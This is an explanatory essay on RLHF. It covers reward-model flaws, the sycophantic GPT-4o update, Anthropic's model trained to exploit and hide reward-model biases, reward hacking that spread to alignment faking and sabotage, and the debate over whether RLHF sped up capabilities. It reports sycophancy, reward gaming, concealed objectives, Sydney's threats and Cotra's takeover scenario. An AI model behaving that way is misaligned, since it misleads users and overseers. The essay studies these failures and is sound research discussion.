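### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, a gap between what users approve of and what is good for them affected ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

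OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including fresher data and the treatment of user memory, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

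OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned button presses into a reward. Users hadn't rated the new answers that the model wrote in training, so a learned model presumably predicted which button they would press. If so, its predictions may have been quite accurate. The problem was at least partly in what users reward, which is the gap that Gao's experiment couldn't measure. A larger reward model would have predicted users' approval better without fixing this problem.

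The same weakness affected OpenAI's checks. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect of a model trained to be liked. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. In an earlier statement, reproduced on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

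*GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who had helped lead the InstructGPT team before leaving OpenAI, as saying that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, users who press a button have no instructions and nobody to ask about doubtful cases, and they are also the people being flattered.

### A policy that knows about reward models

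In all these cases, the policy finds flaws by trial and error. A policy that has read about reward models might look for their flaws deliberately. Anthropic's researchers built such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), to test whether investigators could discover its objective. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they trained it to believe in 52 invented biases of reward models. One was that reward models give recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs.

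The experiment shows that a language model can act on general beliefs about what gets a high score. The model had practiced exploiting only some of the biases, but it also exploited others it had only read about. The experiment doesn't show that real reward models have such flaws, or that ordinary training produces a policy that seeks them out, since the researchers gave the model that objective on purpose.

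*Diff Mining* describes a way to detect this kind of training by comparing a fine-tuned model's raw token scores with the original model's on ordinary text. "Chocolate" stood out, and "AI" was among the top tokens, which pointed to the theme connecting the biases. On Spanish text, the method found color words, which matched another of the invented biases.

### Cheating on a programmed reward

Many recent reports of cheating by AI systems concern coding agents, whose reward often comes from a program that runs tests. If an agent makes the tests pass without solving the task, the flaw is in the tests, and there may be no learned reward model involved. Shang, Strauss and colleagues point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that such verifiable rewards are imperfect proxies too. Tests cover only some of what a program should do, and a math checker usually ignores the steps and may misread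 the answer.

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be cheated on. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, for instance by pretending to be aligned and by sabotaging research code. RLHF afterwards improved its behavior in ordinary chat, but much of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated.

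This result applies to learned reward models only by analogy. It suggests that exploiting a reward can change how a policy behaves elsewhere, so the harm may not be limited to a few bad answers. The experiment doesn't test whether the same would happen to a policy that learned to score well with a flawed reward model by giving longer or more flattering answers.

Programmed rewards can also fail when the policy doesn't exploit them. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to follow two formatting rules at once. When they gave half credit for each rule, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. When they gave credit only for following both, it could learn both. Both schemes tended to work if the model was about equally likely to follow either rule at the start.

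### Do benchmark scores predict the result of training?

To avoid a bad reward model, a developer can look up its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the benchmark from which Christian's team took its ten reward models. It has 1,865 prompts on six subjects, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, the reward model has to score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. Other prompts have several right answers. If the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, for example, the reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer without strongly favoring red over green. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark, and the best reached 84.1%.

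These scores predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices. But best-of-16 is mild optimization. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 1.8 by Gao's formula, and the policy that generates the answers does not change.

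The results were different for reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained one policy, Tulu 3, with 17 of the reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had a different lineage from the policy. Some, for example, started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama model, which has the same pretrained base as Tulu 3, so the training after pretraining also mattered. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

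Other researchers have also found a weak connection between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF. In *R-Align* (2026), two language-model judges scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2. Each was used to train the same policy, and the reward rose steadily both times. But the policy trained with the slightly higher-scoring judge, which was also the larger one (32 billion weights against 14 billion), collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions.

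Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models and used another reward model as the ground truth to measure how much the language models improved. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and this improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They got similar results when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

Their explanation is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, though some mistakes do no harm and a few even help. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a passable one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to give the passable answer than the best one. Training first raises the probability of the passable answer, because the policy gives it so often, and can then stall for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the passable answer −1, the policy learns the best answer without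 this delay. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy. They also designed a measure of accuracy that ignores mistakes about answers with below-average scores. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but still not well.

Newer benchmarks are meant to close what *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the "proxy gap", the difference between how well a reward model ranks fixed answers and how well a policy trained with it performs. *Personalized RewardBench* claims that its scores correlate much more strongly with policy performance than those of other benchmarks, on the narrower task of judging answers by an individual user's preferences.

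### What larger reward models have and haven't fixed

Larger reward models predict labels better and usually withstand more optimization. In Gao's experiments, β declined smoothly enough with size to be predictable. The 2024 study of direct preference methods found that smaller models relied more on simple features, such as length, on unfamiliar texts. Malik and colleagues found that larger reward models scored higher when the training method was the same, although a model with only 8 billion weights topped their list, ahead of several with 70 billion. As in the early papers, none of these experiments includes a reward model trained from scratch.

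A larger reward model seems to reduce exploitation but not eliminate it. The policy can train for longer before quality falls, but developers still have to decide when to stop, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to that. A larger model also doesn't correct labels that reward the wrong thing, as happened with GPT-4o, and it may not help against a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to attempt this, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could.

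## Did RLHF research mainly advance capabilities?

Reward models helped turn language models into products, and some alignment researchers concluded that this was RLHF research's main achievement. They called the research capabilities work, meaning research whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more profitable, regardless of its motive.

The criticism that RLHF research mainly advanced capabilities predates ChatGPT. In an online discussion in 2022, Sam Marks, then new to the field, argued that RLHF might become part of a solution to alignment. Another participant replied that companies would adopt RLHF anyway, because their products would otherwise embarrass them. By developing it first, the participant argued, safety researchers were helping those companies sell products sooner and freeing their staff for other capabilities work. Marks agreed that safety researchers should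 generally work on what companies neglect, but thought RLHF might be important enough to be an exception.

### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF?

In early 2023, Christiano published a defense of his RLHF work from 2017 to 2020. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. He argued that RLHF would matter more as models improved, but that by then companies would have developed it without help from safety researchers.

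Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he was very confused by this, coming so soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. In his view, ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of that effect to RLHF.

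Christiano thought other differences mattered much more than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and had made it easy for anyone to try. The public also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He thought people would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 was released. He expected that a version of ChatGPT trained only on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he cited comparisons he had seen between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. The differences were real but modest.

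Habryka answered that good dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gives developers finer control over a model, for example to stop it saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Another commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only slightly but prevent many more bad ones. The difference could then be small on benchmarks but large to a company deciding whether to release the product.

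Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about who else would have built it. Habryka argued that no capabilities-focused lab had its own RLHF system by then except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind did publish Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences, in September 2022, but Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, helped build it. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would have done this or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it was removing a commercial bottleneck.

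Habryka also objected that people had earlier defended RLHF research by saying it might not happen without them, so they couldn't now excuse its commercial effects by saying someone else would have done it. Christiano said he had always expected RLHF to happen, and that the value lay in doing it earlier. In the 2022 discussion, he had counted it as a success that companies were adopting RLHF faster than they otherwise would.

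His position is consistent if the head start helped safety research while RLHF was still commercially unimportant, and others would have caught up by the time it mattered. But if the head start lasted until ChatGPT, it would have brought its release forward as well as giving safety researchers more time with a working system.

Christiano conceded that the benefit had been smaller than he hoped. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to start working on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He said the most compelling argument against the value of the work was that researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He thought the strongest argument that actual harm was done concerned safety-motivated people helping to train language models, with or without RLHF.

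### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Users called it Sydney, after its internal code name, and it threatened and insulted some of them. Habryka saw this behavior as evidence about what happens without RLHF.

Habryka's argument relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen, based on Sydney's behavior, that Microsoft had not used OpenAI's RLHF process. If Gwern was right, he wrote, using RLHF instead of supervised training on chat transcripts made the difference between an economically viable product and an unviable one. Hostile users had been attacking ChatGPT for longer, with much less disastrous results.

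Another commenter accepted the guess but blamed poor supervised training. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though the commenter believed neither had been trained with RLHF. Habryka found this explanation plausible but remained skeptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

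Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. Comparisons of the two davinci models hadn't tested this kind of attack. In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, whereas ChatGPT had launched on GPT-3.5. The two chatbots therefore differed in base model and web access, and perhaps also in RLHF and the quality of their training data. Sydney shows that a capable model can still be a badly behaved product, but leaves open how well careful supervised training would have worked.

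### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Christiano at first thought the $10 billion figure was totally unreasonable. GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and Microsoft's willingness to invest had all affected AI spending too. If each got credit on the same scale, he thought, the effects would add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain.

Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google. He thought the total varied by about 50% between years, and that about half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. By these estimates, product success accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion is 8 to 20% of that amount.

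This resolved much of the dispute about money. Christiano hadn't realized that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. $10 billion is only 2 to 5% of that total, which he said he was probably happy to agree with. He also pointed out a flaw in the argument that the effects add up to too much. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

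Another commenter thought the total was inflated. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, with average salaries of $300,000 and twice that per person for equipment, each would have about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a staff of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies together spent about $50 billion, so $10 billion would be a fifth of their spending.

Habryka and Christiano still disagreed about how much the extra money had shortened the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

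| Input | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | 2–5% of the total | About $10 billion, the same amount |
| Effect of this money on AGI, per dollar | No extra weight | 3–5 times the average |
| Delay if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small | At least half |

Christiano estimated that 2 to 5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. His overall estimate, shown in the table, was one to four weeks. Habryka argued that much of the new money would go directly toward AGI, so he gave it three to five times the usual weight, which turns one to two weeks into three to ten weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, which raised his average further.

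The table's last row matters most for judging RLHF. Half of Habryka's estimate is 4 to 8 weeks. If supervised training would have produced 90% of ChatGPT's effect, Christiano's estimate for RLHF falls to between 0.1 and 0.4 weeks, or less than three days. Their estimates could therefore differ by a factor of 20 to 40 for RLHF, compared with about four to eight for ChatGPT.

Neither of them specified how fast investment was growing, though Christiano listed this among the things that matter. Suppose that AGI arrives when yearly investment reaches a fixed level, that investment multiplies by g each year, and that ChatGPT raises it permanently by a fraction x. AGI then arrives earlier by

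ln(1 + x) / ln(g) years

If investment doubles every year, an increase of 2 to 5% brings AGI forward by 1.5 to 3.7 weeks. If it grows by 20% a year, the same increase brings it forward by 5.7 to 14 weeks, because the rest of the field takes longer to make up the difference. These ranges are close to the two men's estimates, although neither derived his figure this way. An ordinary disagreement about growth could therefore matter as much as Habryka's multiplier.

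Christiano later added a footnote about his work on RLHF and early language-model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He "wildly" guessed that he was among the top 100 people accelerating AI progress but not the top 10, that he had sped it up by a few tenths of a percent, and that he had shortened the time until powerful AI by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days). He thought it would be wrong to dismiss this as unimportant, but he did not see major harm in a public awakening like the one ChatGPT caused coming a week early.

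### Small accelerations and overhangs

The AI safety company Conjecture criticized Christiano's defense in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Conjecture argued that researchers shouldn't assume others would soon find whatever seems obvious to them, because markets become efficient only under heavy competition, and before ChatGPT the few people working at the cutting edge of machine learning had faced little commercial pressure. It also argued that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration this way, the accelerations would quickly add up.

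*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also claimed that progress compounds, so a slight increase now could bring catastrophe significantly closer. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that the "small increase" in the post's graph equaled the progress the field would otherwise make in a third to a half of the time left until catastrophe. He added that under exponential growth, a boost brings the deadline forward only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, with no extra effect from compounding.

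Conjecture gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment, compounding at 20% a year. After ten years, the $2 billion becomes $12.4 billion, but if all other investment also grows at 20%, the discovery's share of the total stays the same, and so does the number of weeks by which it moves the deadline. Shah's reply is correct for exponential growth. If progress speeds up faster than that, as another commenter thought possible, an early boost could matter more. The argument that many small accelerations add up doesn't depend on compounding.

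Christiano's other main defense concerned overhangs, which are gaps between what existing technology could do and what people have so far got it to do. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, then realized their mistake and invested very quickly, making progress slower at first but more abrupt later. He would rather reach transformative AI when training runs already cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion and spending could still jump.

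The argument depends on time being worth more later than now. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to being dangerous. In a reply to Conjecture, he suggested that making AI look one year more advanced today might bring the final deadline forward by only half a year, because hardware, training and product development still take time. The world would lose a year of the current period but gain half a year near the end, and the two would cancel out if time near the end were twice as valuable.

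He thought faster progress had probably gone from beneficial to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and that further acceleration was now harmful on balance, but less so than people would think if they ignored overhangs.

Conjecture objected that there is no clear line between removing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. According to Conjecture, a small group of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for years before laboratories began training models to use it, and this delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano disputed this history. He thought that the technique spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that laboratories had discussed it many times before then.

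A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* proposed a stricter test, under which closing an overhang early is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly have closed it anyway and closing it has no further effect on what people invest or discover. ChatGPT probably fails the second condition, since much of Habryka's complaint was that it drew in more money and competitors. Christiano could still be right, because he claimed only that overhangs make acceleration less harmful, but someone has to estimate how much less.

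People also disagreed about how well the world would use extra time late in AI development. In December 2022, Christiano told Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture that he expected 5 to 50% of AI investment to go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1 to 5%, and doubted that funders could tell useful research from useless research. If Alfour was right, a later year may be worth no more than an earlier one, and the overhang argument is much weaker.

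### Hidden problems and lower standards

Some critics thought RLHF was harmful apart from its effect on the speed of progress, because it removes visible misbehavior and so might hide problems that developers would otherwise have to solve. In the 2022 discussion, one participant complained that any company could now train away surface-level failures without addressing their cause, and that this gave models an incentive to learn deception.

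Christiano accepted that RLHF can leave in place behavior that looks fine but is actually bad. But researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, or deliberately train models with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures that worried him most, in which a model misleads or overpowers its overseer. He also doubted that visible problems force companies to look for deep solutions, since a company without RLHF would probably try many other quick fixes first.

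Buck Shlegeris separated this objection from several others in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022). He thought it was bad that superficially aligned models would probably fool some researchers and policymakers. But a little RLHF is enough to produce such a model, so he didn't think a boycott by safety researchers would have made much difference. He was closer to the critics on research to make RLHF itself more efficient, which he thought probably helped alignment but might also boost capabilities. He therefore preferred that researchers do it privately, and he didn't normally recommend funding it.

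A related objection was that human feedback could never align very powerful systems, and that work on RLHF hid this and weakened what should have been a firm consensus. Christiano said this would be a pretty powerful argument if its premise were true, because most of the benefits he claimed would then disappear. But he thought nearly all the arguments against the approach apply only to systems above human level, by an unknown margin. He considered it an open empirical question whether models would learn to behave well only until they could get away with behaving badly, and wrote that existing arguments might justify a 50% probability of this, but not 90%.

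The worry about standards had some basis. A later essay, *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, criticizes people who say that RLHF has shown alignment to be quite tractable. It rejects the view that alignment is a single trait that rises whenever a model does more of what people like, and that safety only requires this trait to grow faster than capabilities. The essay concedes that someone else would probably have invented RLHF anyway, so the people who did may have had little actual effect.

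### Is RLHF less safe than imitation?

Many people on LessWrong preferred to leave a pretrained model as a text predictor and get useful work from it in other ways, such as prompting it carefully or filtering its outputs. One commenter argued that a pretrained model's outputs are reassuring because they follow the distribution of real-world text, while RLHF changes the model's output distribution in ways nobody understands.

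Some of the evidence for this was weaker than it looked. Critics had cited the repetitive outputs of text-davinci-002 as an effect of RLHF, but OpenAI had trained that model on supervised examples instead. Anthropic researchers had also found that models trained with RLHF expressed a desire not to be shut down, but their pretrained models without RLHF did much the same once they were large enough.

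Shlegeris thought RLHF was reasonably likely to be safer than prompting because it gets more out of a model, so developers can reach a given level of usefulness with a less capable one. David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, replied that human raters often prefer an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". He argued that ordinary text that sounds well reasoned also tends to be right. Filtering preserves this connection because it selects from such text, but reinforcement learning can break it.

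Marks and two colleagues built a toy model of this. It has three components, which push for answers that are true and persuasive (a), only true (b), or only persuasive (c). The weights α, β and γ add up to 1:

truth = αa + βb, persuasiveness = αa + γc

Suppose each weight is 1/3, components a and b average 1, c averages 1.5, and all three components have a standard deviation of 1. The average answer then has a truth score of 0.67 and a persuasiveness score of 0.83. If developers keep only answers with a persuasiveness score of 1.5, the average truth score rises to 1.0, because a contributes to both scores. If training instead changes the weights to maximize persuasiveness, it puts all the weight on c. Persuasiveness again averages 1.5, but truth falls to 0.

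Shlegeris had already answered that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ends up at the original distribution reweighted by reward, which needn't be worse than filtering. Christiano added that the toy model's result comes from its limited capability, since its weights can't raise truth and persuasiveness together. Marks agreed that the toy model could not represent the reweighted distribution. He doubted that his example explained real overoptimization, which also occurs when developers only pick the best of many answers.

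Lawrence Chan gave an example where the two methods do differ. A million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the reward model scores one faulty sentence at 100,000. A filter that keeps only sentences scoring above 99 outputs the faulty one about once in 10,000 draws. With a KL penalty, λ has to exceed about 7,200 to keep the faulty sentence below half of all outputs. At that strength, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training has hardly any useful effect. Capping the reward would fix this, which suggests that safety depends more on the details of both methods than on whether developers use reinforcement learning.

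### What later developments add

Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well is the easiest part of the dispute to test. The closest published comparison is probably InstructGPT, whose largest version beat GPT-3 85% of the time and the model trained only by imitation 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to score gaps of 1.73 and 0.99, so imitation alone accounted for about 0.74 of the 1.73-point improvement over GPT-3, or roughly two fifths. Even allowing for RLHF's extra data, this result is hard to reconcile with either Christiano's claim or the view that RLHF was the only important difference.

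Customers may also care less about such differences than labelers do when comparing answers side by side. The early, imitation-only version of InstructGPT did not set off a race with Google. That version was released to developers rather than the public, so its modest reception is consistent with both Christiano's emphasis on ChatGPT's release and Habryka's emphasis on RLHF.

Direct preference optimization makes it more plausible that some substitute for RLHF would have appeared. But the method was derived from RLHF's objective, so without the earlier research it might have come later or not at all.

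Reasoning models raise the question of whether RLHF research contributed to training methods that increase capabilities, which the 2023 exchange barely discussed. Christiano had argued that RLHF doesn't seem to increase the capabilities most directly relevant to risk, and speeds up AI mainly by making it more useful. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make language models better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-R1 was trained this way with GRPO, a variant of the PPO algorithm that early RLHF teams used. Both follow the same basic loop of sampling, scoring and reinforcing answers.

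Experience running this loop for RLHF presumably made it easier for engineers to run it with a program scoring the outputs. If so, the early research contributed to capabilities in a way that neither Habryka nor Christiano included in his estimate. The size of the contribution is unclear. PPO came from work on games and simulated robots, and both OpenAI and DeepMind had years of experience with reinforcement learning before they applied it to language models. Verifiable rewards also don't need human comparisons or a learned reward model, the parts of RLHF that safety researchers had worked hardest on.

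OpenAI could reduce some of this uncertainty by taking the base model behind the first ChatGPT, training it only on good dialogues, and asking people to compare the result with ChatGPT. That would show how much RLHF improved the answers, but not whether 100 million people would have tried the other version within two months, or when Google would have reacted. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Christiano's team had worked on something else, and the benefits he claims also depend on that comparison. Shlegeris thought it quite plausible that RLHF work had noticeably sped up AGI, and that this was probably bad. He answered "I'm not sure" when he asked himself whether the work had caused massive net harm.

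## Did its originators present RLHF as a solution or as a baseline?

Christiano's defense of his RLHF work depends on it having been a first step, because most of the benefits he claims went to later research. Since 2022, defenders of RLHF have often said that its originators never thought it was more than that. Because this is easy to say once a method's limits are well known, statements from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 are better evidence of what the originators thought than anything they wrote afterwards.

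### What they said before ChatGPT

In a 2018 podcast interview, Christiano said the goal for a weak AI is easy to state, because you want it to do something that looks good to you. He thought this answer fails for an AI much smarter than its overseer. His example was an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up whatever the AI could do that people don't understand. He described a second problem, in which a system does what people want during training but something catastrophically different after deployment.

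He was then working toward iterated amplification, and expected the human's part in it to be minimal by the end of training. He wasn't sure that alignment was very hard, but said he worked on it because it plausibly was.

The DeepMind agenda of the same year attached a disclaimer to its "one-stop" ambition. In 2019, Ziegler's team, which included Geoffrey Irving, presented its experiments as a step toward debate and similar methods.

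By December 2021, OpenAI's customers had been using an early InstructGPT for most of a year, and Christiano had left the company to work on theory. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, he treated the low-stakes case, where no single decision can do much harm, as a warm-up problem. He explained that a good reward function is enough in that case, because developers can keep retraining the system on its latest behavior and it will recover from its mistakes. If a chatbot gives someone a bad recipe, for example, the damage is small and developers can use the complaint in the next round of training. But if an agent can disable its overseers with one action, they may not get a chance to retrain it.

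In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published an argument about what would happen if developers simply scaled up training by human feedback. She imagined a company that trains a very capable model on many kinds of tasks and takes no specific countermeasures. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Raters make mistakes and have biases, so a dishonest answer sometimes gets a higher rating than an honest one.
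2. A model that understands its situation can predict what raters will reward. Training then favors a model that aims for high ratings, which Cotra called "playing the training game", over one that stays honest when honesty costs it reward.
3. This model looks well behaved as long as people control its training and can catch most misbehavior.
4. After deployment, many copies of the model do work that people can't follow. At some point they can get more of what they want by taking control than by pleasing their overseers.

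Cotra concluded that this path would probably lead to an AI takeover. The second step is the most open to dispute, because a model could learn honesty first and keep it, and nobody knows how often training would replace that honesty.

When a commenter asked why people who worried about safety had worked on RLHF, Cotra gave three reasons, as she understood them. First, it was better to train on human feedback than to train on automatic rewards, such as winning games or proving theorems, and wait for the system to become smart enough to generalize to being helpful. Second, researchers needed working human feedback before they could test debate or recursive reward modeling. Third, they needed a realistic baseline to tell whether a new method did better.

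Cotra added that many of these researchers, "certainly including Paul [Christiano]", agreed that pure human feedback would probably lead to takeover. Her account is secondhand, but it predates ChatGPT. Six months later, Christiano's view was that existing arguments might justify a 50% probability of deceptive behavior, but not 90%. This sounds less pessimistic but is compatible with Cotra's account, because he was discussing systems trained with simple countermeasures and she had assumed none.

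She also thought safety researchers should no longer spend much time refining pure human feedback, for example by reducing the number of labels it needs. Her first reason is now partly out of date, because laboratories have gone back to automatic rewards for mathematics and code.

OpenAI made the most explicit statement in August 2022, when Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote in *Our approach to alignment research* that they did not expect RLHF to be sufficient to align AGI. They called it a "core building block" of the proposals they found most promising. They noted that RLHF assumes people can accurately evaluate what a model does, and expected this assumption to fail as models took on harder work, such as writing a large program whose flaws nobody can find. Models might then learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. The statement appeared three months before the release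 of ChatGPT, which Christiano believed Schulman's team had built.

### Why build the simple version first?

In his January 2023 account, Christiano described views he said he had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and then train it to take highly rated actions. He expected simple versions of this approach to run into trouble and possibly not to work at all.

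His reasons were that consequences are hard to evaluate and that a system might take a treacherous turn, behaving well until it can overpower its overseers. It could then cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct, and developers would struggle to estimate during training how likely this is. The 2018 interview supports his recollection fairly well, since he was already talking about work that nobody can judge and about catastrophic changes after deployment.

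Christiano's reasons for building RLHF anyway were largely about how a field makes progress. Until someone built RLHF, few people would care that it wouldn't fix some speculative problem, especially while existing systems misbehaved in many more ordinary ways. Researchers could also learn more about a method's failures by studying a working system than by argument alone. He thought RLHF could already solve the problems that a lot of older alignment research addressed. In his view, that research would be necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of feedback, so it was useful to find out how much it needed.

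One of Christiano's early plans fits this explanation. Before the 2017 experiments, he considered using feedback generated by a program, which would have been enough to show that a system could learn from a practical number of judgments. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more persuasive.

Debate and recursive reward modeling, the more ambitious methods, also need the same kind of learned reward as RLHF, because they rely on human judgments that are slow and expensive. Christiano thought both methods were plausible ways to align systems mildly more capable than people. He also expected the engineering experience to be useful even if later alignment methods looked very different.

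He did not want anyone to count progress on RLHF automatically as progress on alignment. Research on it, he wrote, needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. The work he was most excited about included:

- preventing failures that are too rare or too costly to appear in the training data
- getting correct answers in areas where overseers can't easily judge them and no other feedback exists
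- fixing cases where a model apparently knows something, or knows what people want, but doesn't act accordingly
- creating small, controlled examples of dangerous failures, such as a treacherous turn.

A method that only made a chatbot more pleasant or cheaper to train would be unlikely to pass this test. Christiano still tentatively favored general improvements to RLHF, such as better feedback and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model fail.

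### Texts that promised more

Some of the same people were also very hopeful, partly because they thought RLHF could help build AI systems that would solve alignment, even if RLHF didn't solve it directly. The August 2022 post that warned about RLHF also says that "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas", OpenAI could probably build systems aligned well enough to advance alignment research substantially. The plan was to train models with human feedback, train other models to help people judge outputs, and eventually have AI systems do the research.

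Leike gave his reasons in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, published on December 5, 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. He wrote that a few years earlier, AGI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch on games. Such agents would have known little about human values, so developers would have had to create an objective without that knowledge to build on, and probably also teach the agents what people care about. Language models made this much easier because they come "preloaded" with detailed knowledge of human preferences and developers can change their objectives fairly easily.

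This is the clearest case of an originator of RLHF revising his account of the problem because of pretrained language models. Leike's revision came ten months before Barnett's similar essay and went further. Barnett made no claim about what GPT-4 cares about, whereas Leike also counted it as good news that language models were "surprisingly easy to train to behave more nicely". But by Cotra's argument, a model that only wanted high ratings would also behave nicely.

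Leike also took encouragement from the experiments. He had thought it reasonably likely that the 2017 work would fail. When labelers preferred InstructGPT to a model more than 100 times its size, he called the result "absolutely wild" and said that even a factor of five would have amazed him. Training had used about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes, few enough that people could have rated every episode by hand. He warned that this was still "easy mode", because the models weren't yet smarter than people.

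His goal had changed too. In 2018, Leike and his colleagues had called a method a stopgap if it would stop working as agents improved. Now he wrote that he had given up looking for a once-and-for-all solution after the rise of large language models. He wanted a "minimal viable product", an automated researcher that could make faster progress on alignment than people can. Recursive reward modeling would not scale indefinitely, but he was optimistic partly because it now only had to scale far enough to supervise this researcher.

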